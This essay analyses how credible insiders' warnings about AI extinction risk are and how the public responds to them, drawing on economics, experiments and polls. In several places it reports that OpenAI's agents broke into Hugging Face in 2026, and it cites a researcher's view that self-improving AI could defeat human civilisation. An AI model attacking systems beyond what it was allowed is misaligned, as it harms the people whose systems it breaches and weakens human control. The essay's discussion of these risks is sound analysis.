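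Listeners can learn from an adviser's bias too. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that a rational leader may benefit from consulting a biased adviser. If a general who supports nearly every war advises against one, the leader learns a lot, but would have learned almost nothing from his support. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this to foreign policy and argued that such unexpected advice alerts leaders to harm in a way that a neutral adviser can't. By the same logic, a warning of extinction from Yann LeCun, who has dismissed the idea for years, would be much better evidence than another one from Eliezer Yudkowsky.

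The best-informed adviser is often also the most biased. A minister might have to choose between a lab's chief scientist and a professor who shares the public's interests but has never seen the newest models. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) show that consulting both isn't always best. In their model, a leader may have to drop the adviser who shares her aims to keep the better-informed one truthful. If the better-informed adviser becomes even more biased, she should replace him instead.

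### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A listener begins by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is extremely dangerous. She believes the chief executive of an AI company would warn the public with probability 0.9 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.6 if it weren't, perhaps because warnings attract attention. When he gives a warning, Bayes' rule tells her how far to change her mind:

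(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14 per cent

She has also been following one particular employee, who would resign in protest with probability 0.05 if the danger were real and 0.005 if it weren't. If that employee resigns, the calculation is:

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.005) = 0.005 / 0.0095, or about 53 per cent

The employee's resignation would be stronger evidence of danger than the chief executive's warning. She probably won't resign even if the danger is real, but she is ten times as likely to resign if it is real as if it isn't. The chief executive is only one and a half times as likely to warn if it is real.

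Suppose the company has 1,000 such employees. The listener didn't pick one to watch beforehand, and she learns only that at least one has resigned. If the danger is real, at least one resignation is almost certain. If it isn't, the chance is still 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3 per cent. Her estimate of the probability that the danger is real therefore stays at about 10 per cent.

She would learn much more from the number of resignations, which she should expect to be about 50 if the danger is real and about 5 if it isn't. If 19 people resign, she should lower her estimate to about 2 per cent, but if 21 resign, she should raise it to about 70 per cent. Real evidence is less decisive, because the calculation assumes that she knows the probabilities exactly and that employees decide independently, when in practice one resignation can prompt others.

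Few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon before he resigned, so for most of them the news was closer to "one of Anthropic's about 5,300 employees resigned" than to "Coxon resigned". By contrast, anyone could have listed the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award before knowing which of them would warn of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now do, and Yann LeCun does not. The three winners are a fairer sample, though a very small one.

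### Are the warnings marketing?

The 0.6 in the example allows for a chief executive who has other reasons to warn, and many critics would put it higher. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) collects several critics' views from June, when both companies had just applied to sell shares to the public. Gary Marcus, an academic known for attacking AI hype, said their talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulation that would sideline its competitors, and LeCun has argued much the same. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, thinks the real dangers are lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power, which are already here.

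Without accusing anyone of lying, Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it. Customers who hear that AI could wipe out civilisation may conclude that it can handle everyday tasks such as email.

Some investors do seem to think this way. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Axios that existential risk, if anything, helps the companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves. Others feared that talk of the risk would backfire and lead the White House to take a stake in the companies (Axios, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026).

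The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and that they opened at $111.50. Two months of alarming statements by its staff evidently hadn't scared investors away. But this doesn't show that the warnings helped, since Anthropic's revenue had just grown by 47 per cent in a quarter.

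If the marketing theory were completely right, company leaders would be equally likely to warn whether or not the danger was real. The listener in the example should then ignore their warnings and keep her estimate at 10 per cent. She shouldn't lower it, because a worthless warning isn't evidence of safety.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) thinks the theory is plainly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, he points out that researchers without company ties are just as worried, citing AI Impacts' survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. He also counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton had worked at Google for a decade when he began to warn.

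The dates Alexander cites are more persuasive. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in the industry, Dario Amodei debated with Yudkowsky and others how to deal with the risk of superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He held these views before he founded Anthropic, so he can't have adopted them to sell its shares. But he could still have shareholders in mind when he decides when and how to express them now.

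The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain why some employees give up money. Their denials are much weaker evidence against it. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and employees interviewed by Palisade Research said their fears were sincere. They were probably telling the truth, but anyone taking part in a stunt would say the same.

The accusation that companies want favourable regulation is harder to dismiss, at least for Anthropic, if it really drafted the bill that would make it difficult for the government to halt training. But a company can sincerely fear a technology and also lobby for rules that suit it. A company's offer to slow down is weak evidence of fear when it depends on what others do. In June Anthropic proposed a global pause on condition that no competitor took advantage of it. Hardly anyone expected such a pause to be possible soon, so Anthropic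 gave up very little by proposing it. OpenAI did give something up when it paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, so its pauses are better evidence that its managers were worried, though perhaps more about security than about extinction.

The people who dismiss the warnings have interests too. According to Alexander, LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the idea that the warnings are a paid influence campaign. But LeCun was a sceptic long before he had this company, which suggests, as the dates do for Amodei, that his views didn't come from his financial interest.

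### Do insiders play the danger down?

Anthropic told investors in its 26 October prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section took up 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX's had taken up 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

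*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. A prospectus is some way from the cheap-talk end, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. But they are much more likely to sue over a risk it left out than over a remote one it mentioned, so lawyers have good reason to include nearly everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. The sentence about humanity therefore shows that Anthropic thought it prudent to mention the risk, but not that its managers expect a catastrophe.

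Zvi Mowshowitz read the same document closely and had the opposite complaint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he says the document deals with existential risk only briefly and treats most failures to control AI as ordinary engineering problems. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger quite a lot to sound like a normal company.

Employees might have the same motive. Anthropic let employees other than founders sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, but most existing shareholders had to keep the rest for up to 180 days. If a frightening statement lowers the share price, the employee who made it reduces the value of her own shares. Staff also need approval for interviews from a press office that dislikes alarming headlines.

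Insiders may have reason to exaggerate or understate the danger, depending partly on whether fear attracts investors or drives them away, and investors disagree about that. A listener who doesn't know which way a speaker is biased can't correct for it, but she could compare what the speaker's company tells different audiences. If it described the danger in the same terms to legislators, customers and shareholders, she would have less reason to think it was tailoring its message to each.

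### What insiders can see

People at the labs work with models that the public hasn't used, as Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) points out. They can also see how quickly training methods are improving, how often safeguards fail and whether managers follow their own rules. On these subjects, an insider's warning is much stronger evidence than an outsider's.

A warning about encryption in late 2026 was mostly of this kind. After reports that AI might soon break the codes that protect banks and governments, America's National Security Agency said that recent, privately disclosed advances in AI posed "a significant threat" to information security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent company and others then urged organisations to adopt new forms of encryption, according to TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate*. The public couldn't see the evidence, but the agency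 employs some of the world's best codebreakers and had no shares to sell. The companies were also warning of a specific failure that had a specific remedy.

It is harder to check how much AI is speeding up AI research. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded on 5 November that progress there, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying competitors could use it. OpenAI then published richer data about itself and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Both results could be right, since they concern different companies, but outsiders can't examine the redacted evidence for the more alarming one.

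Even complete data on the pace of research would not be enough to forecast extinction. A forecaster would also have to judge whether much more capable systems would pursue goals that people don't share, whether they could overpower everybody, and whether governments would step in first. METR's Ajeya Cotra expects that systems produced by rapid self-improvement could quickly develop new weapons and easily defeat human civilisation. She may be right, but nobody at METR or Anthropic has observed this. An engineer who watches a model write better code each month has no special knowledge of warfare or politics, and the certainty trough suggests that people near a technology can be overconfident.

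Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, stresses that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. This is little evidence of how informed he was, because he had done similar work at OpenAI for much longer. But his experience was in training models, which made him much more qualified to say that they were improving quickly than that they would kill everyone by the end of the decade.

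*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in *Breakthrough Journal*, recommends examining how a catastrophe would supposedly happen and the assumptions behind any probability. Its two authors have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment and admit that they aren't experts on AI. Their advice is still good, and a listener can follow it without deciding whether the speaker is honest.

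### Many voices, fewer sources

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and a warning from any one of five researchers would triple the odds. If all five warn her and they reached their views independently, the odds rise by a factor of 3^5, or 243, which brings her estimate to about 96 per cent. If all five are repeating one argument that they read in the same place, it should count only once, and her estimate should rise only to 25 per cent.

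The real warnings are somewhere in between. Mother Jones describes the people who most fear existential risk as a small world and notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano. In 2017, Christiano and Amodei were the only two members of OpenAI's safety team. Hinton planned to pass on Christiano's estimate when he warned European leaders in November 2026. A newspaper reader could easily count Cotra, Christiano, Amodei and Hinton as four separate witnesses.

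METR takes no money from the labs, but it depends on them for access and has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that situation must withdraw from the work.

Amodei's 2013 debate helps to show that he is sincere, but it also makes his warnings less informative about what happens inside Anthropic, because he held the basic belief years before he saw any of the company's models. Many safety researchers likewise took their jobs because they were already worried. The experience of people who changed their minds at work is more informative. Hinton, for example, had largely ignored the danger until he saw what Google's models could do.

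Shared beliefs can still be correct. Astronomers also share most of their assumptions, and that doesn't make their eclipse predictions doubtful. But astronomers can point to thousands of successful predictions, and people who forecast an AI catastrophe have no similar record.

### Past alarms

In January 1986 engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters warned that rubber seals might fail in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and the next day the *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed this for years, but in 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica.

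Other alarms were wrong. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who studied butterflies, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, partly because farmers adopted higher-yielding crops. AI has had false alarms too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear that people would misuse it. It released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

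The engineers and chemists described a specific mechanism within their own expertise, whereas Ehrlich made a sweeping forecast about farming and economics. This fits the idea that insiders deserve most trust on what they know directly. But these cases are famous because of how they turned out, so we can't use them to estimate how often scientific alarms come true. To do that, someone would have to list many alarms before anyone knew the outcomes.

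A successful warning can also look like a false one afterwards. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great.

All past warnings of human extinction must have been false, or we wouldn't be here to count them. That would be so even if some had been reasonable when people made them, so their failure is weak evidence against the next one.

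Shorter-term predictions are a fairer test of the people who make them. Amodei's fear of an arms race between AI companies has largely come true, though he helped cause it by founding one of them. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Testers could check by September 2027 whether any model has that ability, without waiting for one to use it.

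## How do audiences respond to warnings about AI?

Researchers, pollsters and campaign consultants have studied how the public reacts to warnings about AI, mostly in the United States. They have measured beliefs, support for policies, and willingness to act, which don't always go together. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone may believe it without supporting a new law, or support the law without writing to their representative.

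### Who gives the warning

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found almost no difference in persuasiveness between scientists and news outlets as sources of messages about AI's effect on the environment. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text about AI and energy, which was either favourable or unfavourable and came from either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth group read nothing.

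Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The unfavourable text lowered this by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a news outlet. The messenger noticeably affected only one of the many outcomes measured, people's interest in a fridge with AI, and with so many comparisons that difference could easily be due to chance.

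Both groups were ultimately hearing from scientists, though, because the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found. The result therefore doesn't help much in predicting how people would react to a chief executive or to an engineer who has just resigned.

Beliefs also changed much more than policy views. The unfavourable texts lowered beliefs about AI's environmental effect by 29 points on average, but raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5 points on a scale of the same length. They lowered people's stated plans to use AI by 9 points, but had no clear effect on whether people preferred an ordinary thermostat to an AI one. The survey did not measure actual purchases or votes.

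An experiment in China comes closer to comparing insiders with academics. In *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026), 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post came from scientists, AI companies, governments, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Participants reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading it, and rated the post's credibility and their fear of AI. Zhang has published the data and the design, but apparently not yet the results. Only about 106 people saw each source, so a comparison of scientists with companies would probably miss any difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. An AI company is also a very different source from a former employee.

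No good experiment compares how people respond to warnings from lab insiders and from academics. Researchers could easily design one that shows everyone the same warning and randomly attributes it to a current lab employee, a former employee, a chief executive or a professor. But it would need a lot of participants. Each group needs roughly 16/*d*² people to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, that means 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 for all four messengers.

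Surveys of trust are a poor substitute for studies of how people respond to warnings about AI. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Scientists are fairly well trusted in most countries. But someone who distrusts Sam Altman may still be alarmed to hear him call his own product dangerous.

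### Testimony or demonstration

When Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, most listeners can only take his word for it. Another way to persuade people is to explain how researchers reached a conclusion, so that listeners can judge the reasoning themselves. *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* (Kim, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Missouri, compared the two approaches in an experiment with 1,435 people.

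People who read a detailed explanation of the scientists' methods accepted the message more than people who read only the experts' conclusions. Kim's analysis suggests this was mainly because they felt less pressure to agree. But the explanation won no more support for a policy than the experts' conclusions did. The message was about the effect of climate change on Miami, where scientists have measurements and models to explain. Someone who warns about superintelligence has much less evidence of this kind to present.

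That changed a little in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women that the consultancy ran in late July and mid-August. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they're hearing. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

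For August, the consultants replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

This is weak evidence. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or publish their scores. It also didn't randomly assign people to hear one script or the other. The consultants made other changes to the script, any of which could have helped. They dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, and added a claim that it is dehumanising and an admission that its dangers sound like science fiction. They were looking for a message that would win support for AI safety rules, so they weren't neutral about what they found.

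The July groups supported all six policies that Engagious described to them, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. In August, the policies included requiring labs to report incidents and to have a way to switch off an AI in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. If other Americans feel the same way, campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction to win support for such rules.

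### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics say that warnings of extinction divert attention from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading disinformation or reproducing social prejudices. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits.

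Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them much more. In AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically draw attention away from present problems.

This is the largest experiment on warnings about AI covered here, and the two researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. It answers the critics only in part. A person filling in a questionnaire can be very concerned about two things at once, but a parliament has limited hours and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Discussion of extinction could therefore still crowd out discussion of disinformation in parliament and the press, even if it doesn't do so in readers' minds.

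### Jobs, children and extinction

Extinction warnings may be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey comparing 18 messages about AI risk, which covered six themes. In each of 15 questions, they saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes.

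The method can only rank messages against each other, so one theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages would have led people to sign petitions or none would. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include a group that saw no message or check whether anyone signed anything. Their focus groups also complicate the advice about jobs. People cared a lot about losing their jobs to AI, but rarely connected this with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

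Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigns, so they know the practical problem well but have a strategy to defend. They ran the test nine months before the Hugging Face attack. The Engagious groups raise the possibility that extinction seemed abstract in 2025 because nobody could point to an incident.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. However, they measured only which messages people found compelling and did not track which laws those people later supported.

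### Fear, hope and an hour at Harvard

The tone of a warning may matter as well as its subject. For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Roniger tested this on 1,200 Americans. She compared a control group with groups that read frightening, hopeful or mixed accounts of existential risk from AI.

Fear raised people's estimates of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Hope increased support for regulation in general the most. So a campaigner who wants a pause might choose a different tone from one who wants a licensing law. Both fear and hope made people more likely to say they would read about the subject or discuss it with others. Hope apparently increased support for regulation because hopeful readers were more confident that it would work. But readers reported that confidence themselves, and Roniger did not assign it at random, so her explanation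 is less certain than the effect itself.

She also found that Republicans already saw more risk than others but supported regulation less. If that is right, frightening them further would probably achieve little. A bigger obstacle may be the distrust of bureaucracy that Engagious noticed among conservatives in its focus groups.

Roniger suggested that future studies question people both before and after they hear a message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of this kind, conducted at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both times.

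On average, respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5 per cent before the event and 56.9 per cent after it, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Sixty-one per cent gave the same answer both times. Respondents chose from seven ranges, most of them 15 or 20 points wide, so the average would rise by about six points if three in ten people moved up one range. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

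People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. These results fit the idea that an argument has the most effect on people who haven't heard it before, but two experts are far too few to show that expertise makes people resistant.

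The study had no control group, and people answered the second survey as soon as the event ended, when some may have wanted to be polite to the speaker. The speaker was also one of the two people who wrote up the results. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction. Most Americans wouldn't, so the results are weak evidence of how they would respond if they attended.

### Polls before and after September 2026

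None of these studies shows that a change of mind lasted beyond the day. Polls can track opinion for years, but they can't separate the effect of a warning from that of other news. The best opportunity to look for such an effect is September 2026, because Jacob Coxon's resignation on the 8th and the statements that followed reached a huge audience within days. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says that 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

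In March 2026, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos began asking Americans what impact AI was having on society. The share who thought it was negative rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in the four days to 20 September. The September poll of 1,277 people had a margin of error of three points, so chance alone could explain the rise. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The answers hardly changed, and in September 53 per cent expected more harm.

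These questions may have missed the sort of change the warnings were likely to cause. Someone who already thought AI was bad for society in August could become much more afraid of extinction in September and still give the same answer.

In November 2023, 43 per cent of the 1,989 Americans surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. A year later, the figure was 36 per cent in a survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, despite the letters and statements of 2023. It then rose during 2025, according to YouGov (2025).

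By September 2026, liberals and conservatives had diverged in their concern about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the figure for conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. The rise among liberals is by far the largest change in any of these polls, but the warnings may have had little to do with it, because over the same three years AI systems improved enormously and President Trump sided with those who want to develop them quickly.

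Other September polls differ on how partisan the subject is. For Politico, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September. Seventeen per cent of Trump voters and the same share of Democratic voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). A week later, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Republicans may be less worried than Democrats overall but about as likely to hold the most extreme fear.

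Three polls from 2025 and 2026 don't show whether public fear of AI rose or fell, because each asked a different question and one surveyed only registered voters. In October 2025, 53 per cent of Americans told YouGov it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In May and June 2026, 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In Politico's September 2026 poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk.

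A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a forum post about AI and public opinion, points out that people may interpret the word "concerned" differently when asked about extinction from AI. Some may answer according to how likely they think extinction is, and others according to how bad it would be. Someone who thinks it almost impossible could still be very concerned about it.

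### Slowing down, and doing something about it

In May 2026, before Coxon resigned, 71 per cent of Americans already said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). This limited how many people the September warnings could win over. In the Reuters poll that month, 55 per cent thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing.

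Support for slowing AI development depends heavily on what slowing down means. Eighty-six per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent of Americans favoured a pause and 31 per cent wanted development to continue. Public First also asked in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, and support for a pause ranged from 45 to 51 per cent across the six countries. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in the same week, reports that very few Americans wanted to stop AI altogether. Respondents wanted medical breakthroughs and to stay ahead of China.

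These figures are good news for people who campaign for safety standards, and less good for those who want a permanent ban. But people give up nothing by telling a pollster that companies should slow down, so a politician would also want to know whether the issue will affect how anyone votes.

Jain's poll suggests that, at least before the summer, almost no voters treated AI as a priority. Only 6 per cent named it as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction left it out of their top two, and this group made up 25 per cent of all voters.

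These people may not have really meant it when they called extinction likely. They may also think it is far off, or that nothing they do would make a difference. Each explanation would require a different kind of warning. People who doubt the danger might respond to evidence such as the Hugging Face attack, but people who feel powerless need to hear what they could do and why it might work. Roniger's hopeful texts seem to have given her readers roughly that.

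Jain questioned voters weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and three months before Coxon resigned. Asking them the same question again would help show whether those events made AI an issue that people vote on.
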